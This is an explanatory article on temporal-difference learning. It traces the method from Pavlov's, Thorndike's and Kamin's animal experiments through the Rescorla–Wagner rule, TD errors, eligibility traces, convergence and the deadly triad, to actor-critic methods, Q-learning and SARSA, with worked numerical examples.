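# Temporal-difference learning as a model of adaptive behaviour

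## Reward, prediction and learning by trial and error

Temporal-difference learning is a method of learning to predict future reward. The learner, which can be an animal or a computer program, compares each prediction with the next one and corrects the earlier one by the difference, without waiting for the final outcome. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the 1980s, drawing heavily on psychologists' findings about animal learning. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern close to the method's correction signal. This work bears on an older question in psychology about how much of the behaviour that looks purposeful needs a purpose to explain it.

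### A dog and a cat

A dog salivates without training when food enters its mouth. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied how dogs come to salivate at things that are not food. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a demonstration with a dog whose salivary duct had been surgically moved to open on the outside of its cheek, so that observers could measure the flow. On several earlier occasions, the experimenters had started a metronome and immediately fed the dog. This time they started the metronome but gave the dog no food. Saliva began to flow after nine seconds, and eleven drops came within 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where its food usually appeared and licked its lips.

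Psychologists call this classical conditioning. The metronome is the cue (the "conditioned stimulus") and the food is the outcome (the "unconditioned stimulus"). Nothing the dog does affects whether the food comes, so it can only learn what to expect.

In his 1898 monograph *Animal Intelligence*, Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University, described shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in sight outside. Box A had a wire loop six inches above the floor, which opened the door when a cat clawed it, bit it or rubbed against it. Most cats at first clawed and bit at everything within reach until they hit the loop by accident. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, then 90, then 60. Its times kept falling unevenly, and each of its last nine escapes, out of 24, took ten seconds or less. Thorndike proposed that the pleasure of success "stamped in" the movement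 that had led to it, while the useless movements died away.

Thorndike (1911) turned this into the law of effect in a later book, also titled *Animal Intelligence*. When an animal makes several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there, while those followed by discomfort become less likely. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. This definition doesn't mention the strengthening of responses, so the law isn't true merely by definition. He also thought delay mattered a good deal, and expected that a cat would almost never form the habit of turning a button if the door opened only 500 seconds later.

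One of Thorndike's boxes, box Z, had no mechanism. He opened it himself whenever the cat inside happened to lick itself or, for other cats, to scratch. Licking has no natural connection with doors, yet the cats learned to start licking as soon as he put them in. With practice the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and a movement or two of the tongue, which someone who had not seen the earlier trials might have taken for a request to be let out.

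### Why pairing is not enough

Both experiments are consistent with the idea that learning only requires two events to occur close together in time. Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, found a case in which two events occur close together but learning fails.

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. While they pressed, he presented a three-minute cue that ended in a brief electric shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue has no effect, and a ratio near zero means the rat has almost stopped pressing.

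One group of rats received eight pairings of shock with a noise and a light together. When Kamin then tested them with the light alone, their median ratio was .05, so they had learned to fear it. Another group received the same eight pairings, but after sixteen pairings of the noise alone with shock. Their ratio for the light was .45, close to the .44 of rats that had never encountered the light in training. The pre-trained rats had learned nothing about the light that Kamin could detect, and he called this effect blocking. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, he reported that blocking also occurs when the light and the noise are exchanged, and that raising the number of joint pairings from eight to 24 does not overcome it.

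Kamin first guessed that the rats failed to notice the light because they were attending to the noise. His data ruled this out, at least for the first joint presentation. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 showed less fear the first time the light accompanied it, before they could learn from any shock whether the light mattered. When the noise and light came together without a shock, a single trial was enough for rats to start treating the combination differently from the noise alone. The rats could use the light when it gave them new information, but in the blocking experiment it gave them none because the noise already predicted the shock.

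So learning depends on surprise, a gap between what the animal expects and what it gets. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) supports this reading with a later experimental finding that changing the size of the outcome when the new cue appears restores learning about that cue. The mechanism is still open to dispute. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguished theories in which a predicted outcome loses its ability to produce learning from theories in which a redundant cue loses its ability to become associated with the outcome. On both kinds of theory, pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough to produce learning.

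### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea of surprise into an equation, of the kind in which the predicted outcome loses its power to teach. After each trial, every cue $i$ that was present changes as follows:

$$V_{\text{new}}(i) = V_{\text{old}}(i) + \eta\,\Big[\lambda - \sum_j V_{\text{old}}(j)\Big]$$

$V(i)$ is the associative strength of cue $i$, roughly how strongly it predicts the outcome. $\lambda$ (lambda) is the actual outcome, which is larger for a bigger shock or a better meal and zero when nothing comes. The sum runs over all the cues $j$ present on the trial, so it is the animal's total prediction. The bracket is the prediction error, outcome minus prediction. $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error goes into the correction. According to Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the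 brain*, the two important assumptions are that animals learn only when events violate their predictions and that the predictions from separate cues add up.

Blocking follows from the two together. Let the shock count as $\lambda = 1$, let $\eta = 0.2$, and start every cue at zero.

In the group without pre-training, the first joint trial has an error of 1, so the noise and the light each gain 0.2. On the next trial they together predict 0.4, the error is 0.6, and each gains 0.12. After eight trials each is at about 0.49, so together they predict nearly the whole shock.

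In the pre-trained group, the noise is first presented alone. Its associative strength rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and reaches 0.97 after sixteen trials. When the light is added, the prediction error is only 0.03, so the light gains less than 0.006 on that trial and ends at about 0.01. The table compares calculations of this kind with the ratios that Kamin measured (a low ratio means strong fear).

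| Pairings with noise alone | Pairings with noise and light | Measured ratio for the light | Calculated strength of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | .05 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 8 | .26 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 8 | .45 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 24 | .45 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0 | .44 | 0 |

Only the order of the calculated values is meaningful, because the learning rate is arbitrary and the rule has no formula for converting associative strength into bar presses. But a single line of algebra gives the right order, including the partial blocking after four pairings with the noise.

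### Two things the rule cannot do

The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not represent time within a trial. It updates the strength of the cues once, at the end of the trial, so the order in which they appeared has no effect. In dogs, however, order strongly affects learning. One of Pavlov's colleagues put acid in a dog's mouth and followed it, five to ten seconds later, with the smell of vanillin. After 427 pairings, the smell still did not make the dog salivate. When he presented a different odour before the acid, 20 pairings were enough. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the vanillin should have become a strong cue long before the 427th trial.

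Niv and Schoenbaum (2008), in *Dialogues on prediction errors*, give an everyday example of the same difficulty. Someone expects a superb wine from the label on the bottle, then finds the cork dry and crumbling. Their expectations drop immediately, before they taste the wine. A rule that compares a prediction only with the final outcome cannot account for this change.

The other failure concerns cues that predict other cues. Another colleague of Pavlov's took a dog that already salivated to the metronome, showed it a black square for ten seconds, waited fifteen seconds, then sounded the metronome without giving food. The square had never produced saliva before, but by its tenth showing, Pavlov reported, it drew five and a half drops in the 25 seconds before the metronome began. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains its power from being paired with another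 cue, without food.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the wrong answer here however the trials are counted. If the square and the metronome belong to one trial, the outcome is 0 and the metronome alone produces a prediction of 1, so the error is −1 and the square's strength falls below zero. If the square has its own trial, the outcome and the prediction are both 0, and nothing changes. The rule fails in both cases because it counts only the outcome, not the metronome, as reinforcement.

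Pavlov's colleagues could not extend second-order conditioning by another cue when they used food, and with electric shock they could add only one. Second-order conditioning still matters because much of what people work for gets its value from what it predicts. Niv's example is money, which nobody can eat but which predicts many things people want. Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference rule removes both difficulties by letting errors arise at every moment, so the arrival of a cue that predicts reward can itself produce a positive error.

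### State, reward, value and policy

To describe that rule, we need more terms than "cue" and "outcome". Suppose a woman has just moved to a town and goes out on foot to look for lunch.

Her *state* is her situation at one moment, as far as she can tell it apart from others. Each street corner might be a state, but two corners that look identical to her count as one. *Reward* is the signal she receives at a moment that learning treats as good or bad, and in the theory it is a single number. In this example, a good meal gives 10 and everything else on the walk gives 0. Thorndike's list of satisfiers included company for the lonely as well as food for the hungry. Reward in this sense need not be good for the learner, and Thorndike observed that overeating and drunkenness satisfy people very effectively.

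The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a meal worth 10 that lies three steps away counts for 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 7.29. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it counts for 1.25, so even a small immediate reward can be worth more. Niv notes that discounting this way amounts to assuming a constant chance that the task will end at each step.

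The *value* of a state is the total future reward that the learner predicts from it, with later reward counting for less:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at the present step, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen. A corner with no restaurant can have a high value because of where it leads. A *policy* is the learner's way of choosing an action in each state, such as "turn left at the church". Value depends on policy, since a corner near the best café has little value for somebody who always turns the other way.

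A *dopamine neuron* is a nerve cell that releases dopamine, a chemical that changes how other nerve cells respond and how the connections between them strengthen or weaken. The dopamine neurons relevant here are in the midbrain and send long fibres forward to regions involved in learning and choosing actions, above all the striatum. Niv and Schoenbaum report that these neurons fire three to eight electrical pulses a second at rest. The neurons can also fire in a short burst well above that rate, or drop briefly below it.

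### Three claims that need different evidence

People who write about temporal-difference learning often move between three claims without marking the step.

The claim that temporal-difference learning is a good way to learn is about an algorithm, so no fact about animals could establish it. It needs mathematical proof that the predictions approach the true values under stated conditions, along with programs that use the method to learn hard tasks better than the alternatives do. Dudhabhate and Costa mention programs that learned backgammon and chess to master level. The claim must also specify what the method is good at. Niv and Schoenbaum hold that it is a good way to predict the value of future rewards, "but only that", since it does not learn whether the reward will be wine or beer.

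Temporal-difference learning's success in backgammon is weak evidence that brains do something like it, because evolution could have settled on a worse algorithm. Behaviour is not conclusive either because, as Niv points out, different learning processes can lead to similar choices. Supporting the claim requires recordings of a brain signal that rises and falls as the prediction error should. It also requires experiments that switch the signal on or off and change what the animal learns, since a signal could track the error without affecting learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe both kinds of evidence for dopamine, along with a growing list of exceptions.

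*Behaviour learned this way can look purposeful even if the learner has no intent.* Intent here means representing a result, wanting it, and choosing an action to achieve it. Thorndike was confident that animals could do without intent. He rejected the idea that a need helps to create the act that meets it, and wrote that a mechanism in the nerve cells produces behaviour that seems "beyond mechanism". Building a learner that stores no result, and watching it reliably reach one around obstacles, is enough to show that this can happen. It is much harder to show that a particular animal or person acted without intent. Cat 12's falling escape times are equally consistent with success having stamped in a movement and with the cat having gradually learned that the loop opens the door, and wanting the door open. Edward Tolman and others later found that animals learn about their surroundings even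 without reward, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

An experimenter can tell the two cats apart by making the result unwelcome and then putting each cat back in the box, with no chance to relearn what the loop brings. A cat that acts for the sake of the result should leave the loop alone, while one that merely repeats what worked before should still claw at it. This would have been awkward to arrange in Thorndike's boxes. Spoiling the food would not have been enough, because most of his cats took little notice of it and struggled simply to get out.

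## The temporal-difference error and how the algorithm works

Splitting the definition of value into the next reward and everything after it gives the equation on which the whole method rests:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots] = \mathbb{E}[\,r_0 + \gamma\,(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots)] = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma V(s')]$$

In the last expression, $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ is the next state. The round bracket holds the total reward counted from $s'$, and its average is the value of $s'$. So the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For the woman looking for lunch, the next corner has a value of 8.1, so her meal counts for 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 from three steps away.

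### From the equation to the update

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, calls this a self-consistency equation and points out that it holds only for the true values. A learner that starts with guesses will usually find that the two sides disagree, and it can measure the disagreement after a single step. This is the temporal-difference error, written δ (delta):

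$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$V$ now stands for the learner's current estimates, which may be wrong. The learner corrects the earlier estimate by a fraction α (alpha) of the error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

α is the learning rate, which does the same job as η in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the target, and the update moves $V(s)$ part of the way towards it. $V(s')$ itself stays where it is. It serves as the standard because the learner made that estimate one step later, with more to go on. Correcting one estimate by means of another is called bootstrapping.

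The equation describes averages, but a learner on a particular walk sees only one of the possible outcomes. Jensen's solution is to make each correction small, so that over many occasions the corrections from single steps average out to the right one.

Suppose the woman reaches the next corner and finds the café closed, with nowhere else to eat. Her new state has a value of 0, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 7.29, or −7.29. She lowers her estimate for the previous corner immediately, without waiting for mealtime to pass. The crumbling cork lowers the wine drinker's expectations in the same way. If nothing follows the outcome, $V(s')$ is zero and the error is $r - V(s)$, the difference between outcome and prediction in the Rescorla–Wagner model.

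### A cue, a wait and some juice

A thirsty animal gets a cue at an unpredictable moment, waits briefly, and then gets a juice reward of 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let all values start at 0. Each trial has three errors, which occur when the cue appears, when the cue ends and the wait begins, and when the juice arrives and the trial ends.

The value of the state before the cue stays at 0 throughout. This simplification is reasonable if the cue is rare and comes without warning, because almost every moment between trials is followed by another like it.

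| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error from cue to wait | Error at juice | Value of cue afterwards | Value of wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After full learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Juice omitted after full learning | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

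On trial 1 the juice is completely unexpected, and half of the error is added to the value of the wait, the state just before the juice. The cue's value stays at 0 because the wait was still worth 0 when the cue led to it. On trial 2 the cue leads to a state worth 0.5, so the error at that step is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the cue's value rises to 0.25 before the juice arrives. On trial 3 the appearance of the cue produces a positive error of 0.25.

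On every trial with juice, the three errors add up to 1. Learning moves the surprise earlier but doesn't remove it, because nothing predicts the cue. Jensen shows the same backward movement in a simulated agent that learns to cross a small grid to a goal.

If the juice does not arrive after learning is complete, the animal moves from a state with a value of 1 to the end of the trial, which has a value of 0, and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and it occurs when the juice was due.

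The temporal-difference error also accounts for second-order conditioning. If a black square worth 0 comes before a metronome already worth 1, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the square gains value without any food. The metronome loses value because no food follows it, so on this account the effect should fade if the trials continue.

### Waiting for the outcome instead

A learner could instead wait until the end, add up the reward it received, and correct every earlier prediction towards that total. In reinforcement learning, this is called a Monte Carlo method, after the statistical term for averaging over random samples.

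In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare the two methods using the example of a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey, notices rain on reaching the car, makes good time on the highway, and then gets stuck behind a truck. The journey takes 43 minutes. The "reward" is elapsed time, so a positive error means the driver's estimate was too low.

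| Situation | Minutes elapsed | Predicted total | Monte Carlo error | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, rain | 5 | 40 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 35 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 30 | 40 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Each Monte Carlo error equals the sum of the temporal-difference errors from that row down. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, proves that this always holds (with later errors discounted) as long as the estimates don't change during the episode. Monte Carlo learning corrects the estimate made at the highway exit by the whole eight minutes that the driver lost afterwards, while temporal-difference learning corrects it by five, the amount by which the driver's estimate rose at the next step.

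Temporal-difference learning can also update its estimates sooner than Monte Carlo learning. On another day the driver is stuck in a traffic jam 25 minutes into the trip and now expects the whole trip to take 50 minutes. Temporal-difference learning can raise the original estimate immediately, but Monte Carlo learning has to wait until the car is home. In a task without an end, a plain Monte Carlo learner would never update its estimates.

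Learning from estimates can also give better predictions than learning from actual outcomes, even though the estimates may be wrong. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates this with a board game. A player reaches a new position, which leads to a familiar one that the player has lost from nine times in ten. This time the player happens to win. Monte Carlo learning rates the new position as a winning one, because the only game that included it was won. Temporal-difference learning rates it as a bad one, because it led to a position that usually loses. If the nine-in-ten estimate is right, the temporal-difference rating is more accurate, because that estimate summarises many games and the result of a single game depends partly on luck.

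Sutton also describes how this can go wrong if the familiar position usually loses but always wins when the player arrives from the new one. Temporal-difference learning would then wrongly lower the value of the new position, while Monte Carlo learning would value it correctly. The argument assumes that the chance of winning from the familiar position doesn't depend on how the player got there.

### Sutton's random walk

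Sutton tested the two approaches on a problem small enough to have exact answers. Seven positions, A to G, lie in a row. A walk starts in the middle at D, moves left or right with equal probability, and stops when it reaches A or G. The learner must predict, from each position, the probability that the walk will end at G. The correct probabilities for B to F are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and trained seven versions of the algorithm on them. The versions ranged from the one-step rule above, which he called TD(0), to TD(1), which makes the same corrections as a method that waits for the outcome. In the first experiment, he presented each training set repeatedly until the predictions settled, then measured how far they were from the correct values.

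TD(0) had the lowest average error and TD(1) the highest. *Reinforcement Learning (CS8803-O03)* (2015), a student's replication, reports that the original errors ranged from .19 to .25. The student's own errors were smaller, from .10 to .17, but still supported Sutton's conclusions. The student attributes the difference to unreported settings and newly generated random walks.

Every other version of the algorithm came closer to the true values than TD(1) did. This seems odd at first, because TD(1), after enough repetitions, finds the predictions with the smallest possible squared error on the ten walks in the training set.

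Sutton and Barto use eight short episodes to show how TD(0) and Monte Carlo learning differ. In one episode, the learner starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and finishes with no reward. The other seven episodes start in B. Six finish with a reward of 1 and one finishes with no reward. Six of the eight visits to B end in a reward, so both methods value B at 3/4. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 0, which fits the data perfectly because the only episode containing A ended without a reward. TD(0) gives A a value of 3/4, because the one visit to A led to B, which has a value of 3/4. If what happens after B does not depend on how the learner got there, 3/4 is the better forecast for the next visit to A.

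Sutton proved that when a learner goes over a fixed set of experience repeatedly, with a small enough learning rate, TD(0) settles on the values that would be exactly right if the frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. A learner could also compute these values directly by recording how often each state leads to each other state. With $n$ states, this takes memory proportional to $n^2$ and computing time proportional to about $n^3$. TD(0) reaches the same values while storing one number per state.

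The random walk suits temporal-difference learning especially well, since the next position depends only on the present one, so results on it don't prove that the method is faster in general. Thirty years later, Sutton and Barto still described that question as open, though they reported that temporal-difference methods had usually been faster in practice on tasks involving chance.

### Eligibility traces

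In Sutton's second experiment, the learner saw each training set only once. All estimates started at 0.5, and he tried a range of learning rates. TD(1) was again the worst, but this time TD(0.3), rather than TD(0), had roughly the lowest error.

The juice example shows why, since the cue had no value until the second trial. The one-step rule passes value back only one state per trial, so if ten waits separated the cue from the juice, the cue would stay at 0 for ten trials. Repetition makes up for this when the learner can go over the same data many times, but not when it sees the data only once.

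An *eligibility trace* is a number that the learner keeps for each state, recording how recently it was there. The trace rises by 1 when the learner visits the state, and on every step it shrinks by a factor of γλ, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Each error then corrects all the states at once, in proportion to their traces:

$$e(s) \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e(s) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is the state just left}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta\, e(s)$$

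This is TD(λ), and Sutton's seven versions differed in their value of λ. With λ = 0.5, when the first juice in the example arrives, the wait has a trace of 1 and the cue has a trace of 0.5. The wait gains 0.5 and the cue gains 0.25, so the cue already produces a positive error on trial 2. With ten waits and λ = 0.9, the cue's trace is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the cue gains about 0.17 from the first juice.

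With λ = 0, only the state just left has a trace, and the rule reduces to the one-step rule. With λ = 1 and no discounting, every later error reaches every earlier state in full. In the drive-home example, the later errors in each row add up to the Monte Carlo error. TD(1) therefore makes the same corrections as a method that waits for the outcome, but it can compute them along the way. Sutton estimates that if the longest sequence has $M$ steps, TD(1) will often need only $1/M$ of the memory and computing speed that the waiting method needs.

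Raising λ spreads value back faster, but it also spreads more of the chance variation in each outcome, and the best compromise depends on the task. The figure of 0.3 applies only to ten random walks. Sutton mentions another way to speed up the spread, which is to store the whole sequence and update it backwards from the end. Value then reaches the beginning in one pass, but the learner again has to wait for the sequence to finish.

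### Why guesses can correct guesses

Sutton and Barto say that temporal-difference methods "learn a guess from a guess", which can look circular. In his popular book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas raises the worry that a learner that already had accurate predictions of reward would have nothing left to learn. He replies that the part of the learner that predicts and the part that acts take turns improving each other. That may be true of learners that act, but it can't be the full answer, because predictions also improve in the random walk, where there are no actions to choose.

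Estimates can improve even though the target is partly a guess, because the target also contains a real reward and the guess about everything later is discounted. Suppose γ = 0.9 and no estimate is wrong by more than 10. On average, the target is then wrong by at most 9, since its only error comes from $\gamma V(s')$. If the learner moved every estimate all the way to its average target, the largest possible error would fall to 9, then to 8.1 after another round, and below 0.1 after 44 rounds. Real learners take smaller and noisier steps, but they move in this direction on average.

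When γ = 1, discounting no longer helps make the values accurate, so the algorithm relies on episodes ending. No reward follows the end of an episode, so the value there is 0 by definition. The target for a state just before the end therefore contains no estimate, and accurate values spread back from there, as they did from the juice.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, is the earliest known use of a temporal-difference method. The program scored board positions and adjusted each score towards the score of a later position in the game. But it never adjusted the score of a final position to match who had won, so its learning rule did not tie scores to the results of games. Samuel pointed out that a function that gives every position the same score satisfies this rule perfectly but is useless for playing checkers. He added a fixed bonus for being ahead in pieces, which discouraged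 useless scores without ruling them out.

The program sometimes got worse as it played against itself, and Samuel found that setting its largest weight to zero could get it improving again. He thought this jolted it out of a local optimum. Sutton suggests that the program may instead have drifted towards scores that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. Even so, it eventually rivalled human masters. The charge of circularity is fair against a learner that has only its own guesses to go on, but not against one that receives real reward.

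For a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every state, TD(0) converges to the true values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The policy stays the same.
- The next state and reward depend on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier (the *Markov property*). The odd board game breaks this condition.
- The learner keeps returning to every state.
- The learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The successive rates must add up to infinity, so that the learner can escape any starting point, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies away. A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit satisfies both.

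With a small constant learning rate, the estimates are correct only on average and keep changing in response to recent experience. A constant rate may still be preferable when the environment changes, because old experience goes out of date.

Sutton's 1988 proof covered only TD(0) on tasks that always end, and showed that the predictions converge on average. He wrote that nobody had previously proved any temporal-difference method stable, and he conjectured that convergence also held for values of λ between 0 and 1.

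### How the estimates can diverge

A rich world has too many situations for a learner to keep a separate estimate for each one. The learner must instead use *function approximation*, computing its estimates from a limited set of adjustable weights that many states share. Learning about one state therefore also changes the estimates for others. If the estimates are weighted sums and the learner follows the policy it is evaluating, TD(0) still converges, though not always to the most accurate estimates the weights could give.

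Learning can also be *off-policy*, meaning that the learner follows one policy while estimating the value of another. Jensen argues that this matters for animals, which may learn during sleep from the day's experience, or by watching others. Sutton and Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning the "deadly triad", because together they can make the value estimates grow without limit.

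The best-known example is Leemon Baird's, from 1995. A common version has six upper states and one lower state. One action always leads to the lower state, and the other leads to a random upper state. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0.

The learner is estimating the value of always going to the lower state, but it actually goes there only one time in seven, and so visits all seven states equally often. To correct for this, it learns only from the steps on which it took the lower action and counts each of them seven times. Its estimates are:

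$$V(\text{upper state } i) = 2w_i + w_{\text{shared}} \qquad\quad V(\text{lower state}) = w_{\text{low}} + 2w_{\text{shared}}$$

The learner can represent the right values exactly by setting every weight to 0. Suppose γ = 0.99, $w_{\text{low}}$ starts at 10 and every other weight starts at 1. The estimated value is then 3 for each upper state and 12 for the lower state. The policy always leads to the lower state, so the error is 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88 at each upper state and 0.99 × 12 − 12 = −0.12 at the lower state.

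The six large upward corrections outweigh the one tiny downward correction, so the shared weight rises. This weight counts double in the estimate for the lower state, which supplies the target. With α = 0.01, one round of average corrections raises the upper estimates to 3.89 and the lower one to 13.06, and the error at the upper states grows to 9.04. Further rounds make the estimates grow without bound, even though the true value of every state is zero.

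Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents divergence in this case. A learner that actually took the lower action every time would stay in the lower state, where the error is negative, and its estimate there would fall towards 0. With a separate entry for each state, no shared weight would raise the target. A Monte Carlo learner would correct its estimates towards actual totals of 0, which don't rise when the estimates do. Sutton and Barto note that Monte Carlo methods converge reliably off-policy as well, though often slowly. They add that temporal-difference learning can also diverge in contrived cases where the estimates are not simple weighted sums, so the guarantee does not cover neural networks in general.

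Choosing the weights that minimize the squared errors does converge, but it can converge to the wrong values. In an example from Sutton and Barto, state A leads half the time to B, which always gives a reward of 1, and half the time to C, which always gives 0. The true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. With these values, the error on leaving A is always 1/2 or −1/2 and the error on the second step is 0, so the average squared error is 1/8. Changing B's value to 3/4 and C's to 1/4 makes every error 1/4 or −1/4, which halves the average squared error to 1/16. Because chance decides which state follows A, some error is unavoidable, and a learner that tries to remove it will misjudge B and C.

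These results limit how far the convergence theorems apply to animals. An animal generalises between situations, changes its policy as it learns, and often can't distinguish states that lead to different outcomes. Temporal-difference learning may still work well for animals, as it has in many programs that break the same conditions, but the convergence proof doesn't guarantee this because it assumes a separate estimate for each state.

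### Where the method came from

According to Sutton and Barto, Samuel apparently took his idea from Claude Shannon, who suggested in 1950 that a chess program might improve by modifying its own scoring of positions. Samuel did not mention animals. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, had recognized in 1954 that learning machines might use what psychologists called secondary reinforcers, things that come to reinforce behaviour because they have been paired with food or pain. In 1961 he linked them to Samuel's program.

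Little followed for about a decade, until Harry Klopf revived interest in machines that learn by trial and error. His work, from 1972, drew on the psychology of animal learning. Sutton developed Klopf's ideas in 1978, and in 1981 he and Barto published a model of classical conditioning driven by changes between successive predictions. They recognised the connection with Samuel only after their early work. Also in 1981, they came across a 1977 paper by Ian Witten that contained what is now called TD(0), apparently for the first time in print. Witten had also sketched a convergence proof, but Sutton later concluded that the theorem was probably false.

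In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson combined the method with trial-and-error choice of actions in a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart. In 1988 Sutton treated prediction as a problem separate from choosing actions. He and Barto returned to conditioning in 1987 and 1990 with a fuller temporal-difference model. Barto and colleagues (1990) used this model of animal learning as a computational method for engineering problems.

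## From predicted value to chosen action

A learner that can predict reward still needs a way to choose actions. Barto, Sutton and Anderson's 1983 pole-balancing program used a *critic*, which predicts value, and an *actor*, which chooses actions. Both learn from the temporal-difference error.

### Actor and critic

The critic learns by the one-step rule. The actor keeps a preference $p(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and changes the preference for the action it has just taken by a fraction β (beta) of the same error:

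$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta \qquad\qquad p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \beta\,\delta$$

A common way to turn preferences into choices is the softmax rule, which gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,p(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,p(s,b)}}$$

Actions with higher preferences are more likely, but none ever has a probability of zero.

Suppose the woman looking for lunch reaches a fork. The left turn leads to a corner worth 8 and the right turn to a corner worth 2. With γ = 0.9, these are worth 7.2 and 1.8 at the fork. At first she turns each way equally often, so the critic's value for the fork is the average, 4.5. When she turns left, the error is 7.2 − 4.5 = 2.7, and when she turns right it is −2.7. She gets no food at either corner, but her preference for turning left rises and her preference for turning right falls. As she turns left more often, the value of the fork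 rises towards 7.2 and the error for turning left shrinks towards zero.

This differs from Thorndike's law of effect in one respect. The actor becomes less likely to turn right, even though that leads somewhere with a positive value, because the result is worse than the critic predicted.

### Q-learning and SARSA

A learner can do without a separate actor if it stores a value for each action in each state, written $Q(s,a)$. This is the total discounted reward it predicts if it takes action $a$ now. To choose, it compares the stored values. Chris Watkins introduced the best-known method of this kind, Q-learning, in 1989:

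$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

SARSA differs from it in one term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

In SARSA, $a'$ is the action the learner takes in the new state. The name comes from what the update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning instead uses the value of the highest-valued action in the new state, whether or not the learner takes it.

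The difference matters when the learner sometimes acts at random. Suppose the shortest way to lunch is along an icy canal path. On the path, walking straight on is worth 10 and wandering to the edge is worth −20. The woman wanders to the edge one time in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of stepping onto the path is 0.9 × 10 = 9 under Q-learning and, on average, 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.3 under SARSA. If the ordinary street is worth 7, the canal path has the higher value under Q-learning, but the street does under SARSA.

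Q-learning's answer is right if the learner will soon stop taking random steps; otherwise, SARSA's is. Sutton and Barto simulated a similar choice on a grid beside a cliff. Q-learning found the shortest path, along the edge, but collected less reward than SARSA during training because random steps repeatedly took it over the cliff. If the random steps gradually die out, both methods can settle on the shortest path.

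Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of always choosing the best action while the learner follows a different policy. When combined with function approximation, it has all three elements of the deadly triad.

### Why a learner has to explore

Random steps let a learner discover actions that are better than the one it currently values most. Suppose the woman's first café gives her a reward of 6, and the café next door, which she has never tried, still has a value of 0. If she always takes the action with the highest value, she will eat at the first café forever, even if the one next door would give her 10. No error can correct the value of an action she never takes. For this reason, the proof that Q-learning converges requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state.

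A simple way to explore is to take the action with the highest predicted value most of the time and a random one on, say, a tenth of occasions. The softmax rule explores more selectively, trying actions with higher predicted values more often than those with lower ones. With either method, the learner usually gives up some reward now for information that may bring more later.

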